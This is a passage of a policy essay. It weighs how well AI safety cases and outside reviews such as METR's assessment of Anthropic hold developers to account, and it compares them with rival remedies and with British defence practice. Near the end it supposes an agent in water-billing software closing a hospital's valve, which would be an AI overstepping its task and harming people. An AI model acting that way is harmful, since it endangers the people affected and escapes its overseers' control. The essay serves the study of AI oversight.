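METR had much better access for its work on research speed. It spent eleven weeks on the project, interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, whereas the demonstration for Sizewell B's protection software took 250 person-years. METR examined only one question, but the safety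 of later models may depend on the answer.

Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk under review. But readers have to trust METR on much that they can't check, which METR itself thought far from ideal.

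Even with full access, reviewers may be reading an argument written to support a conclusion already reached. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If both predictions are right, the written rules have little effect, and safety depends on the developer's judgement at the time.

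Anthropic had written down a claim, a threshold and the figures behind them, so METR could use the 1.97 figure to show that Anthropic's wording was too reassuring. A company that only collected evidence could have kept the same number in a spreadsheet, where nobody would have had a reason to compare it with a public statement.

### Remedies, and whether they work

Outside review by people who can see the private version has the best record of any remedy. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written from an unredacted copy, found that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. Reviews therefore seem to improve the documents, but the correction to the August report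 took twelve weeks, and Anthropic's models had improved by then.

Anthropic now has evaluators working inside the company, and Amodei wants every frontier developer to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. This should shorten the delay, because evaluators could object before publication. It also creates a risk, familiar from other industries, that evaluators who spend months with a team come to share its assumptions. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators.

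Other proposals would give reviewers skills and standards. In a policy statement, OpenAI backed two Californian bills, SB 813 on a system for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It also wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the plan doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. Britain's defence suppliers waited years for that sort of detail after 2005.

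A cheaper idea is to have a second team argue that the system is unsafe. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper shaped much of the research on AI safety cases, suggested that reviewers consider such a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence looked at risk cases and rejected them. But the risk case in the Nimrod review was largely a new name for the safety case, meant to replace it. The ministry's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether a rival document would work if it were written by people paid to find hazards the developer missed.

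None of this shows that safety cases make AI models safer, and other industries haven't settled that question for their own products either. The evidence so far is about whether safety cases are honest and complete, which is easier to observe than whether they prevent accidents.

### Rules that are harder to argue around

The dispute over the factor of two makes a fixed technical requirement attractive. If a law bans live internet connections during training, a developer can't comply by writing a good argument. A requirement for proof is similar, because a checker either accepts or rejects the proof.

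But Anthropic's threshold was also a fixed number, and it only moved the argument to how to measure the speed of research. A fixed rule is hard to get round only if people can easily tell whether a developer has met it. They can easily check halting times, waiting periods and network connections, but not claims such as "twice as fast" or "adequately safeguarded".

Feakins and colleagues dislike Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that safety cases could gradually become hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to stay flexible. British defence practice suggests that flexibility and hard standards can coexist, since the Ministry of Defence now sets goals and holds each supplier to an agreed technical standard. A well-tested argument for one type of system could supply the fixed rules for the next, as long as somebody checks that the systems are alike.

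For the water company, a regulator could require the firewall proof outright. It could also ban billing software from closing a hospital's valve without a person's approval, once a reviewer had thought of that possibility. But it could not write a fixed rule that the agent must never have the goal of closing the valve, because no existing test would show whether a developer had complied.
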